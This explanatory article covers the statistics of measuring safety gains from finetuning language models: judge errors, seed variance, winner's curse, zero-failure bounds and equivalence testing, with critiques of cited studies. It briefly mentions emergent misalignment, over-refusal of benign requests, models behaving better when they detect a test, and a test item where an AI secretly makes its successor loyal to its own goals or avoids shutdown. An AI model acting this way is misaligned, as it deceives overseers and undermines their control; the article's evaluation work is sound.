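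By the sample-size formula, detecting a halving from a baseline of 2.73% takes about 1,690 prompts per model. On the more likely reading, Anthropic had more than three times as many responses, which explains why the test succeeded. With that many responses, the difference can also remain significant when prompts are related. If Anthropic put each request to the model in both modes, that alone could raise the design effect to as much as 2, but the difference would remain significant unless the design effect exceeded 8. On the less likely reading, a design effect of just over 2 would make the difference insignificant.

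The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety finetuning. Anthropic describes Opus 4.1 as an incremental update that also improved reasoning and instruction following, and any of these changes could have affected the harm rate. In a separate test, an automated auditor held 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, and the share in which the model clearly cooperated with human misuse also fell, by about 25%. Those conversations came from only 290 sets of starting instructions, with four conversations per set, so they too probably amount to fewer than 1,160 independent cases.

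The same addendum also reports that Opus 4 refused 0.05% of benign requests and Opus 4.1 refused 0.08%, and Anthropic called their performance comparable. If those were the true rates, the refusal rate would have risen by more than half, but the comparison had almost no chance of detecting the change. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 113,000 benign requests per model.

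## How do grading errors and training noise hide or imitate a small gain?

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that the judge labels every response correctly and that one finetuned model is representative of its training method. But judges make mistakes, and the same method produces a somewhat different model each time. At a baseline harm rate of 1%, the error from either source can be larger than the gain.

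### How a judge's mistakes shrink the measured gain

A judge can miss a harmful response or flag a harmless one. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful. If a model's true harm rate is p, the judge flags a share s of the harmful responses and a share f of all the others, so the observed harm rate is

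q = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and finetuning lowers the true harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

| Per 10,000 prompts | Baseline | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 100 | 50 |
| Harmful responses that the judge flags | 90 | 45 |
| Harmless responses that the judge flags | 99 | 99.5 |
| Observed harm rate | 1.89% | 1.45% |

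The true rate falls by half, but the observed rate falls by only 24%. More than half of the responses that the judge flags at the baseline are harmless, and making the model safer doesn't remove these false alarms. Even if finetuning eliminated every harmful response, the observed rate would still be 1%, a reduction of only 47%.

The sample-size formula gives about 13,000 prompts per model to detect the fall from 1.89% to 1.45% with 80% power, compared with 4,670 for a perfect judge. False positives cause most of the increase. A judge with 90% sensitivity and no false positives would need about 5,200 prompts, while one with perfect sensitivity and 1% false positives would need about 11,000. The same judge's errors add few prompts at a high baseline, where detecting a fall from 40% to 20% takes about 95 instead of 80.

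### Correcting the observed rate

An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true harm rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In the example, it turns the observed 1.89% back into 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language model judges and notes that the estimate is unbiased when the error rates are known exactly.

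The correction divides both the measured difference and its standard error by s − f, which is 0.89 here, so it doesn't recover the lost power. A difference that wasn't significant before the correction still isn't significant after it.

The evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates from responses that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. Suppose people confirm that 1,000 responses are harmless, and the judge flags 10 of them. The Wilson interval for the false-positive rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. With an observed harm rate of 1.89%, the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.5%, before allowing for chance in the test itself. Sensitivity is even harder to estimate, because a random sample of 1,000 responses from a model with a 1% harm rate contains only about 10 harmful ones.

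*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 94, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Whenever the observed rate of similar pairs fell below 3.2%, the correction would have given a negative estimate, so the researchers set it to zero. If a safety judge had the same error rates and a model's true harm rate were 0.5%, about a fifth of tests with 1,000 prompts would give a corrected rate of zero.

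### When finetuning changes the judge's errors

If the judge makes the same errors on both models, its false positives largely cancel when the evaluator subtracts one harm rate from the other. But finetuning can change a model's style as well as its safety, and the change in style may affect how often the judge makes errors.

Suppose again that finetuning halves the true harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, but the model's new style raises the judge's false-positive rate from 1% to 1.5%. The observed rate then rises from 1.89% to 1.94%, which hides the gain. Now suppose that finetuning leaves the true harm rate at 1% but makes harmless responses easier to recognise, so the false-positive rate falls to 0.5%. The observed rate drops to 1.40%, slightly further than it would after a real halving. The standard correction makes this error worse if the evaluator keeps using the old false-positive rate, because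 the corrected rate then falls from 1% to 0.44%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that earlier studies found small changes in style can make safety judges miss substantially more harmful responses.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers finetuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. Afterwards, the model often answered safety prompts with a single letter too. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The most accurate finetuned version had a measured harm rate of 49%, up from 27%. Much of this increase may reflect lost coherence rather than lost safety, so the researchers recommend measuring coherence alongside harm.

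*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a post by a group of students on the forum LessWrong, re-examined supposedly misaligned responses and found a subtler version of the same problem. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model finetuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. The students finetuned a Qwen model on ordinary datasets, including medical questions, financial advice and fiction. They asked each model 48 questions 15 times each, and GPT-4o judged the answers using the method of the original emergent misalignment study. GPT-4o labelled some answers as misaligned after training on several of the datasets.

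The students read the flagged answers and found that many didn't fit the definition. The model trained on fiction had answered serious questions in the style of a story. A model trained on customer support had said it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, an error the students attributed to ignorance. They then described each training dataset to the judge and told it to look only for a general shift towards misaligned behaviour. The measured rates fell, leaving what the students call trace amounts for the finance and fiction models on some types of question.

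Some of the flagged answers were judge errors only if the test was meant to measure a change in the model's character. Bad advice about electricity, for example, is dangerous whatever its cause, so a test of harmful advice should count it. The revised method gives the judge different instructions for each dataset, which could make it more lenient with some models than with others. In a comment on the post, an author of the original study argues that loose labels matter more for comparing the effect's strength between models than for showing that the effect exists. Measuring a gain from safety finetuning always requires comparing models, so this concern applies to it.

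Judge errors can reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade biology answers from two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen according to the answer key, but 12.7 points less accurate according to one judge's labels, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. This judge was far worse at separating right from wrong answers for Gemma (s − f = 0.09) than for Qwen (s − f = 0.38).

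Correcting both models with the same error rates widened the false gap to 33 points. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimated gap close to zero, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points, because the variance of a corrected rate grows in proportion to 1/(s − f)² as s − f shrinks. A good safety judge would distort the results much less than these did. But a gain of half a percentage point is much smaller than the differences in Fiedler's test, so even a slight change in the judge's errors could hide it. Fiedler recommends estimating s − f separately for each model and treating a clear difference between the two values as a warning.

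### Variation between answers and between training runs

Even with a perfect judge, the same model's harm rate would vary from run to run. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, finetuned small Llama and Mistral models on general instructions, then tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. When they ran the test five times on one model at temperature 0.7, the results varied enough that a lucky or unlucky run could have changed a researcher's interpretation. Results generally varied more for the finetuned models than for the originals.

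The Llama models complied with more unsafe requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Evaluators who test the baseline at one temperature and the finetuned model at another could therefore mistake an effect of temperature for an effect of training.

Training also adds variation. A random seed determines the random parts of training, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. Fraser and colleagues trained five models for each combination of starting model and dataset, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, changing the seed moved a Llama model's rate of compliance with unsafe requests from 73% to 82%. Part of that nine-percentage-point gap comes from randomness in the answers, and rates near zero leave much less room for such swings, so the figure can't be applied directly to a model with a 1% harm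 rate.

Adding prompts measures one trained model more precisely, but it reveals nothing about what another run of the same method would have produced. If the true harm rates of different runs have a standard deviation of τ, and an evaluator tests k runs on n prompts each, the variance of their average harm rate is approximately

τ²/k + p₁(1 − p₁)/(kn)

Testing more prompts reduces sampling error but not the variation between training runs. Suppose a method lowers the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% on average, with a standard deviation between runs (τ) of 0.2 points. The standard error for a single run can't fall below 0.2 points, so the average gain is at most 2.5 standard errors. Even with unlimited prompts and a known τ, the power to show that the method works would be only about 71%. Testing three runs would lower the minimum standard error to about 0.12 points, but in practice the evaluator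 would also have to estimate τ from those three runs, and that estimate would be very imprecise.

No study here measured τ for models with very low harm rates, but evidence from mathematics suggests that variation between runs can dominate. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on its own answers to mathematics problems, keeping those that agreed with its majority vote. They then divided the number of problems the model lost the ability to solve by the number it gained. Resampling the test problems from one training run gave an interval of 0.46 to 0.79 for this ratio, but three training seeds gave values from 0.55 to 1.53. A study with one seed would have understated the uncertainty about threefold, and might have concluded that the method did more good than harm when two of the three runs showed the opposite.

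### When two benchmarks disagree

The choice of benchmark can reverse a result even when the model and the judge stay the same. Vishnubhotla and colleagues finetuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of grade school math problems, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge its responses to several sets of unsafe requests. By the end of training, the model's harm rate was well below the starting model's on SORRY-Bench but higher on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 requests chosen because their intent was clearly harmful.

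Some of this reversal may be chance. The starting model's harm rate was about 5% across all the benchmarks combined, and with 440 prompts per model, an evaluator could reliably detect an improvement only if the rate fell to about 1.6% or lower. But both results could also be true. A harm rate is an average over many kinds of request, and finetuning can reduce some failures while adding others. The overall result then depends on how many requests of each kind the benchmark contains, and adding more prompts in the same proportions would only make the disagreement clearer.

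The choice of judge can have a similar effect. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was finetuned on general instructions, the harm rate measured by Llama Guard fell between the first and fifth passes through the training data, but the share of requests that SORRY-Bench's own judge counted as fulfilled rose overall. The two judges apply different rules, and a model can respond to an unsafe request without giving harmful help. Depending on which judge they used, researchers could have reported either an improvement or a decline.

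### Comparing an unchanged model with itself

One way to measure a test's noise is to run it on a model that hasn't changed. Xu, Yan and colleagues kept a frozen copy of their original model and tested it repeatedly in the same way as the trained ones. Any gain or loss in the frozen copy had to come from the measurement. The spread of these false changes is called a measured null, and a real effect has to be distinguishable from it.

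The researchers gave the frozen model the same 200 mathematics problems twice at a temperature of zero, which should in principle produce the same answers each time. On the second run, the model appeared to lose the ability to solve nine problems and gain the ability to solve six. The main cause was that the server processes requests in batches, and the composition of a batch can slightly alter the rounding in the model's calculations. In a direct comparison, sending requests one at a time instead of in batches reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

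They also tested whether self-training made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. With 10 prompts, the refusal rate appeared to fall by 10 percentage points. They then used 50 prompts with four answers each and ran the test three times on the same stored models. For the model trained by majority vote, the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. Only the second change was statistically significant, and if that had been the only run, it could have been published as a finding that self-training erodes safety. They concluded only that any change was smaller than about 11 points, which is a very loose limit when the change of interest is half a point.

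A single repeat isn't enough to show how noisy a test is. In one analysis, researchers counted the problems that a model had never solved in 128 attempts but later solved at least twice. Comparing two tests of the frozen model gave none out of 25, which suggested that the measure produced no false gains. Across all 110 ordered pairs from 11 tests, however, the rate was 5.8%. Estimates from only four tests ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four were used, and it took nine tests to keep the estimate within two percentage points of the 5.8% rate. These repeats can require little extra testing, because a laboratory that runs several experiments on one model usually tests the untrained version each time.

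When the noise is simple, a calculation can estimate it nearly as well as repeated tests can. For solve rates averaged over 128 answers, a binomial simulation predicted about as many false changes as the researchers measured. Repeated tests are most useful when the noise has sources that the calculation omits, such as batching or an inconsistent judge.

But a frozen model is never trained, so evaluators can't use it to measure variation between training runs or to check whether finetuning changes safety regardless of the method's content. The second check needs a control that goes through the same training procedure without the safety content. Fraser and colleagues built something close to this by finetuning a Llama model on its own answers to ordinary instructions. With one of the two datasets, the model was safer than the original after the first pass but slightly less safe by the end of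 training. Researchers who trained for one pass on safety data and compared the result only with the original model might have credited the data with a gain that the procedure alone could produce.

### Why significant results exaggerate small gains

In a small test, a real but modest gain can reach statistical significance only if chance makes it look much bigger. On AdvBench's 520 prompts, halving a 1% harm rate reduces the average number of harmful responses from 5.2 to 2.6. Fisher's exact test requires a gap of at least six harmful responses for significance, and a larger one if the finetuned model produces any.

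| Harmful responses after finetuning | Fewest baseline failures needed for significance | Apparent relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100% |
| 1 | 8 | 88% |
| 2 | 10 | 80% |

A gap of six responses out of 520 is 1.15 percentage points, which is more than twice the true reduction and larger than the baseline's true harm rate. Every significant improvement therefore overstates the effect. By an exact calculation, the improvement would be significant only about 7% of the time, and the average gap in those cases would be about 7.8 responses, three times the true difference.

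If researchers publish only significant results, the literature will contain the exaggerated estimates and omit the others. Attempts to reproduce such a result with a test of the same size will usually fail, even though the method works. The exaggeration shrinks as power rises. With 80% power, significant results overstate the true difference by only about 13% on average.

### Choosing the best of many variants

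Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the one with the lowest measured harm rate, which is probably low partly by chance. Suppose they test 20 versions on 1,000 prompts each, and every version has a true harm rate of 1%, the same as the baseline. If the results are independent, the best version will give only about 4.6 harmful responses on average, rather than the 10 expected at that rate. The developers will seem to have roughly halved the harm rate, even though none of the versions changed it.

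This bias, known as the winner's curse, also affects public leaderboards. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on 14 capability benchmarks. They repeatedly drew smaller sets of tasks from each benchmark, re-ranked the models, and measured how far the winner's score on the smaller set exceeded its score on the full one. After rescaling for the number of tasks, they estimated that the top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high.

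On SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 programming tasks, the estimated excess was 0.9 points for the two tied leaders among 173 models. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. An error of that size is small compared with a 79% solve rate but nearly as large as a 1% baseline harm rate. The excess would be smaller in absolute terms at a low harm rate, because scores near zero vary less, but it could still be large relative to the gain.

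The simplest protection is to choose the best variant on one set of prompts and measure its harm rate on another. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues checked their correction this way, ranking the models on half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half, 200 times for each benchmark. The winner's first score was wrong by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73.

Selection can also distort results when a program repeatedly generates candidates, tests them and builds on the best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) predicts what share of a selected candidate's measured advantage is real. Across nine settings, its predictions were off by 0.10 on average, but they were much less precise for any single winner. A developer who has already chosen a model therefore can't rely on a formula to estimate how much of its apparent gain was luck, and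 needs to test the model again on new prompts.

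## What can be concluded from zero failures, or from no significant difference?

Safety tests often end with no harmful responses, or with two harm rates that don't differ significantly. A developer may then want to claim that the model's harm rate is below some limit, or that finetuning made no difference. Zero failures can be good evidence that the rate is below a limit, provided the limit isn't too low. A non-significant difference is much weaker evidence that two models are alike, and when failures are rare it is often compatible with both a large gain and a large loss.

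### The rule of three

A test run in which the judge finds no harmful response is a clean result. If a model's true harm rate is p and the prompts are independent, each response is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the probability of a clean result on n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

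The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the exact bound is 0.57%, or one harmful response in 174. This bound is one-sided, and the upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval would be 0.71%.

The rule comes from medicine, where James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand discussed it in a 1983 paper, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when reading reports of operations with no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can rule out a complication rate much above 3%, but not one of 1% or 2%.

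A test that finds no harmful responses gives an upper bound on the harm rate but no useful lower bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the exact confidence interval for such a test always starts at zero, and that when harm is rare, it takes a very large number of samples to get a lower bound above zero. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in several thousand responses.

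Kaur uses the term "false certification" for a clean result from a model whose harm rate is too high. The table shows how often this would happen at several harm rates.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful responses on AdvBench 59% of the time. To keep that probability below 5%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 prompts if the true harm rate is 0.1%, or 299 if it is 1%.

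Requiring zero failures also means that many acceptable models will fail the test. With 299 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate will pass 5% of the time, but a model with a 0.5% rate will pass only 22% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, a model needs a true rate of about 0.075%, a thirteenth of the 1% limit. A larger test that allows some failures distinguishes better between the 1% and 0.5% rates. With about 1,940 prompts and a maximum of 12 harmful responses, a model with a 1% rate would still pass about 5% of the time, while one with a 0.5% rate would pass just over 80% of the time.

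### How much evidence a clean result provides

Kaur measures the value of a clean result with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two candidate harm rates. If the higher rate is p₁ and the lower rate is p₂, the likelihood ratio for a clean result on n prompts is

Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)]ⁿ

If the ratio is 1, the result is equally probable under both rates and provides no evidence about which is correct. A ratio near zero strongly favours the lower rate. The evaluator multiplies the prior odds of the higher rate by Λ to get the odds after the test. The table compares two pairs of candidate rates on 520 prompts, assuming the evaluator initially considers both rates in each pair equally likely.

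| Candidate rates | Chance of a clean result at each | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the higher rate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% and 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59% and 77% | 0.77 | 44% |

In the first row, a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, so it should change the evaluator's mind. In the second row, both models would usually produce a clean result, so observing one barely changes the odds.

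A single harmful response can also be evidence of safety. On 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate would give about five harmful responses, so observing just one favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about seven to one. Between 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful response favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to one. Kaur calculates that a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the higher candidate rate is about 0.13%, and that below this the failure is more informative. A harmful response that researchers can reproduce also proves that the model can produce it, whereas no number of clean runs can prove that a model is unable to.

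The same formula gives the number of prompts required. Suppose the evaluator wants a clean result to reduce the odds of the higher rate to a fraction τ of what they were, and the lower rate is r times the higher one. Setting Λ equal to τ and using the same approximation for small rates gives

n ≈ −ln τ / [p₁(1 − r)]

Kaur gives the following numbers of prompts for comparing a harm rate with half that rate.

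| Higher rate | To halve the odds | To cut the odds tenfold | To cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on what is at stake. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the evaluator starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, the clean result has to lower those odds by a factor of 100 before release makes sense.

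If an evaluator can afford at most N prompts, the formula can be solved for the lowest harm rate at which a clean result provides the required evidence:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

Halving the odds is a modest aim, but a clean result on 100,000 prompts can achieve it only if the harm rate is at least about 0.0014%, or one harmful response in 72,000. Kaur argues that for harms rarer than this, developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

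Above the boundary, Kaur defends benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. At a 1% harm rate, seven of the eight suites in the analysis have enough prompts to keep false certification below 5%, but none has enough to reliably detect a halving of that rate between two models. So a test can be large enough to put an upper bound on one model's harm rate but too small to compare that rate with another model's.

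The 100,000-prompt figure is an assumption about cost. Anthropic has already tested Claude models on 70,000 generated harmful prompts, so some developers may be able to afford a million, which would lower the boundary tenfold if the prompts were independent. The boundary also applies only to a fixed way of testing, and fewer trials would be needed with prompts that cause failures more often.

### What the bound assumes

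Zero failures is weaker evidence of a low harm rate when the prompts are related. Suppose the 520 prompts consist of 52 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family. For such data, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between families. This raises the upper bound from 0.57% to about 0.82%. If every prompt in a family always gave the same result, the test would have only 52 independent trials, and the bound would be 5.6%.

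The upper bound on the true harm rate is also weaker if the judge misses harmful responses. If the judge catches 90% of them, the bound rises from 0.57% to 0.64%. It is a more serious problem if the model can detect a test and behaves better during it. That tendency would affect all of the responses, so adding more prompts of the same kind would not show how the model behaves outside tests.

The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions from real users of chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' questions. Zero failures on these benchmarks therefore doesn't bound the harm rate in ordinary use, which could be much lower because most users never ask for anything dangerous. The comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks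 resemble real attacks. Testing that would require a large public collection of attackers' prompts, and Kaur knows of none.

### Why upper bounds can't be used to compare models

If one model has no failures on 520 prompts and another has none on 2,100, their upper bounds are 0.57% and 0.14%. This fourfold difference comes entirely from the size of the tests. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who use the rule of three to compare interventions may mix methods and so reach incoherent assessments. It also notes that the rule's pessimism compounds when risks are combined. If a model has no failures on 100 prompts in each of ten harm categories, the upper bound for each category is about 3%, but the upper bound on the average rate across all 1,000 prompts is 0.3%.

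It is a similar mistake to compare one model's upper bound with another's measured rate, because the second model's true rate is uncertain too. Suppose the baseline gives five harmful responses to 520 prompts, a rate of 0.96%, and the finetuned model gives none, which puts its upper bound at 0.57%. That bound is well below 0.96%, but the difference between the models is not significant, since the baseline would need six failures against none. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites medical research showing that comparisons with a group that had no events are possible but delicate in small samples.

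### Five failures against three

Suppose the finetuned model gives three harmful responses to its 520 prompts instead of none. Its measured harm rate is then 0.58%, which is 0.38 percentage points, or 40%, lower than the baseline's. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.73, so the difference is far from statistically significant.

The 95% Agresti-Caffo interval for the change in harm rate runs from a fall of 1.56 percentage points to a rise of 0.80 points. In relative terms, an exact calculation puts the finetuned model's harm rate between 9% of the baseline's and about three times the baseline's. The result is therefore compatible with either a large reduction in harm or a large increase.

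*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misinterpretations, including the belief that a non-significant result shows no effect. A large p-value means only that the data would not be unusual if the two rates were equal, and this is also true under many other hypotheses. The measured difference, here a 40% reduction, is the one most compatible with the data.

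Several non-significant results can add up to a significant one. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies with p-values of 0.10, which together have a p-value of 0.01. The same can happen with rare failures. In the earlier example of 10 harmful responses against 5, each out of 1,000, the p-value was about 0.30. If four tests on different prompts each gave that result, the totals would be 40 and 20 out of 4,000, with a p-value of about 0.01. A reviewer who only counted significant results would find none in the four tests and might conclude that the method doesn't work.

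### Testing whether a difference is small enough

To show that two models are alike, an evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. An equivalence test then requires evidence that the true difference is smaller than the margin in both directions. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), supports equivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

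A non-inferiority test requires evidence only that the new model is not worse than the baseline by more than the margin. This one-sided test suits side effects, where an improvement would be welcome.

The example of five failures before finetuning and three afterward does not pass either test with a margin of half a percentage point. The 90% interval for the change in harm rate runs from a fall of 1.37 points to a rise of 0.61 points. Although the finetuned model failed less often, the evaluator can't even rule out that finetuning raised its harm rate by more than half a point.

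Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of prompts when both models answer the same ones. If d is the share of prompts on which only one model fails, m is the margin and the models have the same true rate, the formula is

n = 6.18 × d / m²

where 6.18 is the square of 1.645 + 0.842 before rounding. This gives 80% power for a non-inferiority test. Singh also uses it for equivalence tests, but there both one-sided tests have to succeed, so the power is only about 60%. Reaching 80% requires a constant of 8.56. The table applies both constants to two models with harm rates of 1% that fail on unrelated prompts, which makes d about 2%.

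| Margin | Highest rate the margin allows | Prompts for non-inferiority | Prompts for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1.5% | 4,900 | 6,800 |
| 0.25 points | 1.25% | 19,600 | 27,100 |
| 0.1 points | 1.1% | 122,000 | 170,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. If half of each model's failures are on prompts where the other model also fails, d (the share of prompts on which exactly one model fails) is 1%, and all of these prompt counts halve. Ruling out side effects on rare behaviours also takes many prompts. If a model refuses 0.1% of benign requests, showing that finetuning has not doubled that rate takes up to about 12,400 benign prompts.

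Margins from capability tests are usually too wide for harm rates. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 percentage points to match the tolerance of its difficulty levels. Four models showed a significant difference between the two languages, but the difference was never more than 4.8 points, so the researchers considered performance in the two languages practically equivalent. That may be reasonable for puzzles, but for a model with a 1% harm rate, even a two-point margin would allow the rate to almost triple.

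The evaluator also has to choose the margin before seeing the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that its data would satisfy, and cautions that this figure rules out larger effects but does not establish equivalence. In one replication with 33 cases, the margin was so wide that the researchers called the result inconclusive. For five failures against three, the smallest margin would be 1.37 points, more than the baseline's measured harm rate.

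Developers rarely state a margin, at least when they claim that a compressed model, stored with less numerical precision, is as good as the original. Singh audited 16 such claims from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, and none gave a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a measured result. Singh didn't find that any of the claims were false, and the sample doesn't represent the whole field, but readers had no stated standard to check the claims against.

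Equal scores can also hide changes in which questions a model answers correctly. Of 1,707 comparisons in Singh's collection of public test results, 145 showed the same accuracy before and after compression. In 128 of those, the two versions answered different questions correctly. Safety finetuning could likewise remove some failures and add equally many others, leaving the harm rate unchanged, so reporting both counts is useful.

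### A capability check that missed large losses

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) illustrates what can happen when researchers treat a non-significant loss as no loss. In the study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and privacy violations. The agents trained small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tried to improve their scores on safety benchmarks.

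To rule out methods that made a model safer but less useful, the researchers also tested each trained model on 300 general knowledge questions, 200 math problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions that a program can verify. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

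The methods that Chen and colleagues reported for the ten problems all passed the capability check. General knowledge scores were unchanged or higher in eight cases, and mathematics scores in seven. But instruction-following scores fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check would catch only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, and that it can rule out a collapse in capabilities but can't show that they are unchanged.

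The problem comes partly from the small number of prompts and partly from judging significance by whether intervals overlap. Greenland and colleagues warn that two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is significant. If both scores have the same standard error, the intervals separate only when the scores are at least 3.92 standard errors apart. An ordinary unpaired test needs a gap of only 2.77 standard errors, because the standard error of a difference is √2 times that of a single score. Dividing the study's threshold of 11 to 13 points by √2 gives about 8 to 9 points, so all five of the largest drops would probably have been significant in an ordinary test.

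A paired test could have been even more sensitive, because the original and trained models answered the same prompts. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted McNemar's test to detect whether models perform worse after developers modify them to run faster. They calculate that in a typical case, ignoring the pairing makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is. With the paired test, a drop in accuracy of only 0.79 points across several datasets was highly significant.

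Instruction following fell in all ten runs. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, ten independent runs would all show a fall only once in 1,024 times. These runs were not fully independent, since they used the same 200 prompts and only five starting models, but the consistency still suggests a real loss.

Such a loss could affect the safety results, because a model that follows instructions less reliably may also follow fewer harmful ones. Two of the five largest drops came from the methods against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model processes). The capability check can't show how much of the safety gain, if any, came from this loss.

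A non-inferiority test would have required the researchers to show that the loss was small. Suppose 20% of the instruction-following results changed between the two models, but there was no true loss. A test with 200 prompts could then reliably rule out only losses of more than about 8 points. Ruling out a loss of more than 2 points would take about 3,100 prompts. The researchers designed their check to run in minutes on one GPU, and the larger test would be slow to repeat for all 1,601 methods that the agents proposed. But they could have screened the methods with the quick check and run the larger test only on the ten they reported.

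## Why has the same alignment training produced a large gain in one model and little in another?

In 2026, two teams trained language models on the same kind of synthetic documents, in which AI systems could misbehave but choose not to. In the first study, the documents made a small model choose misconduct far less often on a multiple-choice test. In the second study, which used a more capable model, the documents had a smaller effect on the same test and no significant effect on average when the models worked as agents. A floor effect might explain this, because the second model started with much better scores. But the studies also differed in the training that followed, in how closely the tests resembled the documents, and in how many documents the models were trained on.

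### The large gain

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model learns how an AI should behave partly from what people have written about AI. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (fragments of text) from the web, then trained them on another 50 billion in midtraining, a late stage that uses higher-quality text. The baseline model was trained only on this text. For other models, the researchers added synthetic news stories, textbook chapters, film plots and similar documents, which made up about 1% of the text. One set of these documents shows AIs choosing the aligned action in high-stakes situations, and another shows them choosing the misaligned one.

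The test consists of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misaligned option always offers some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The harm rate here is the share of questions on which the model picks that option, averaged over four wordings and both orders of the answers.

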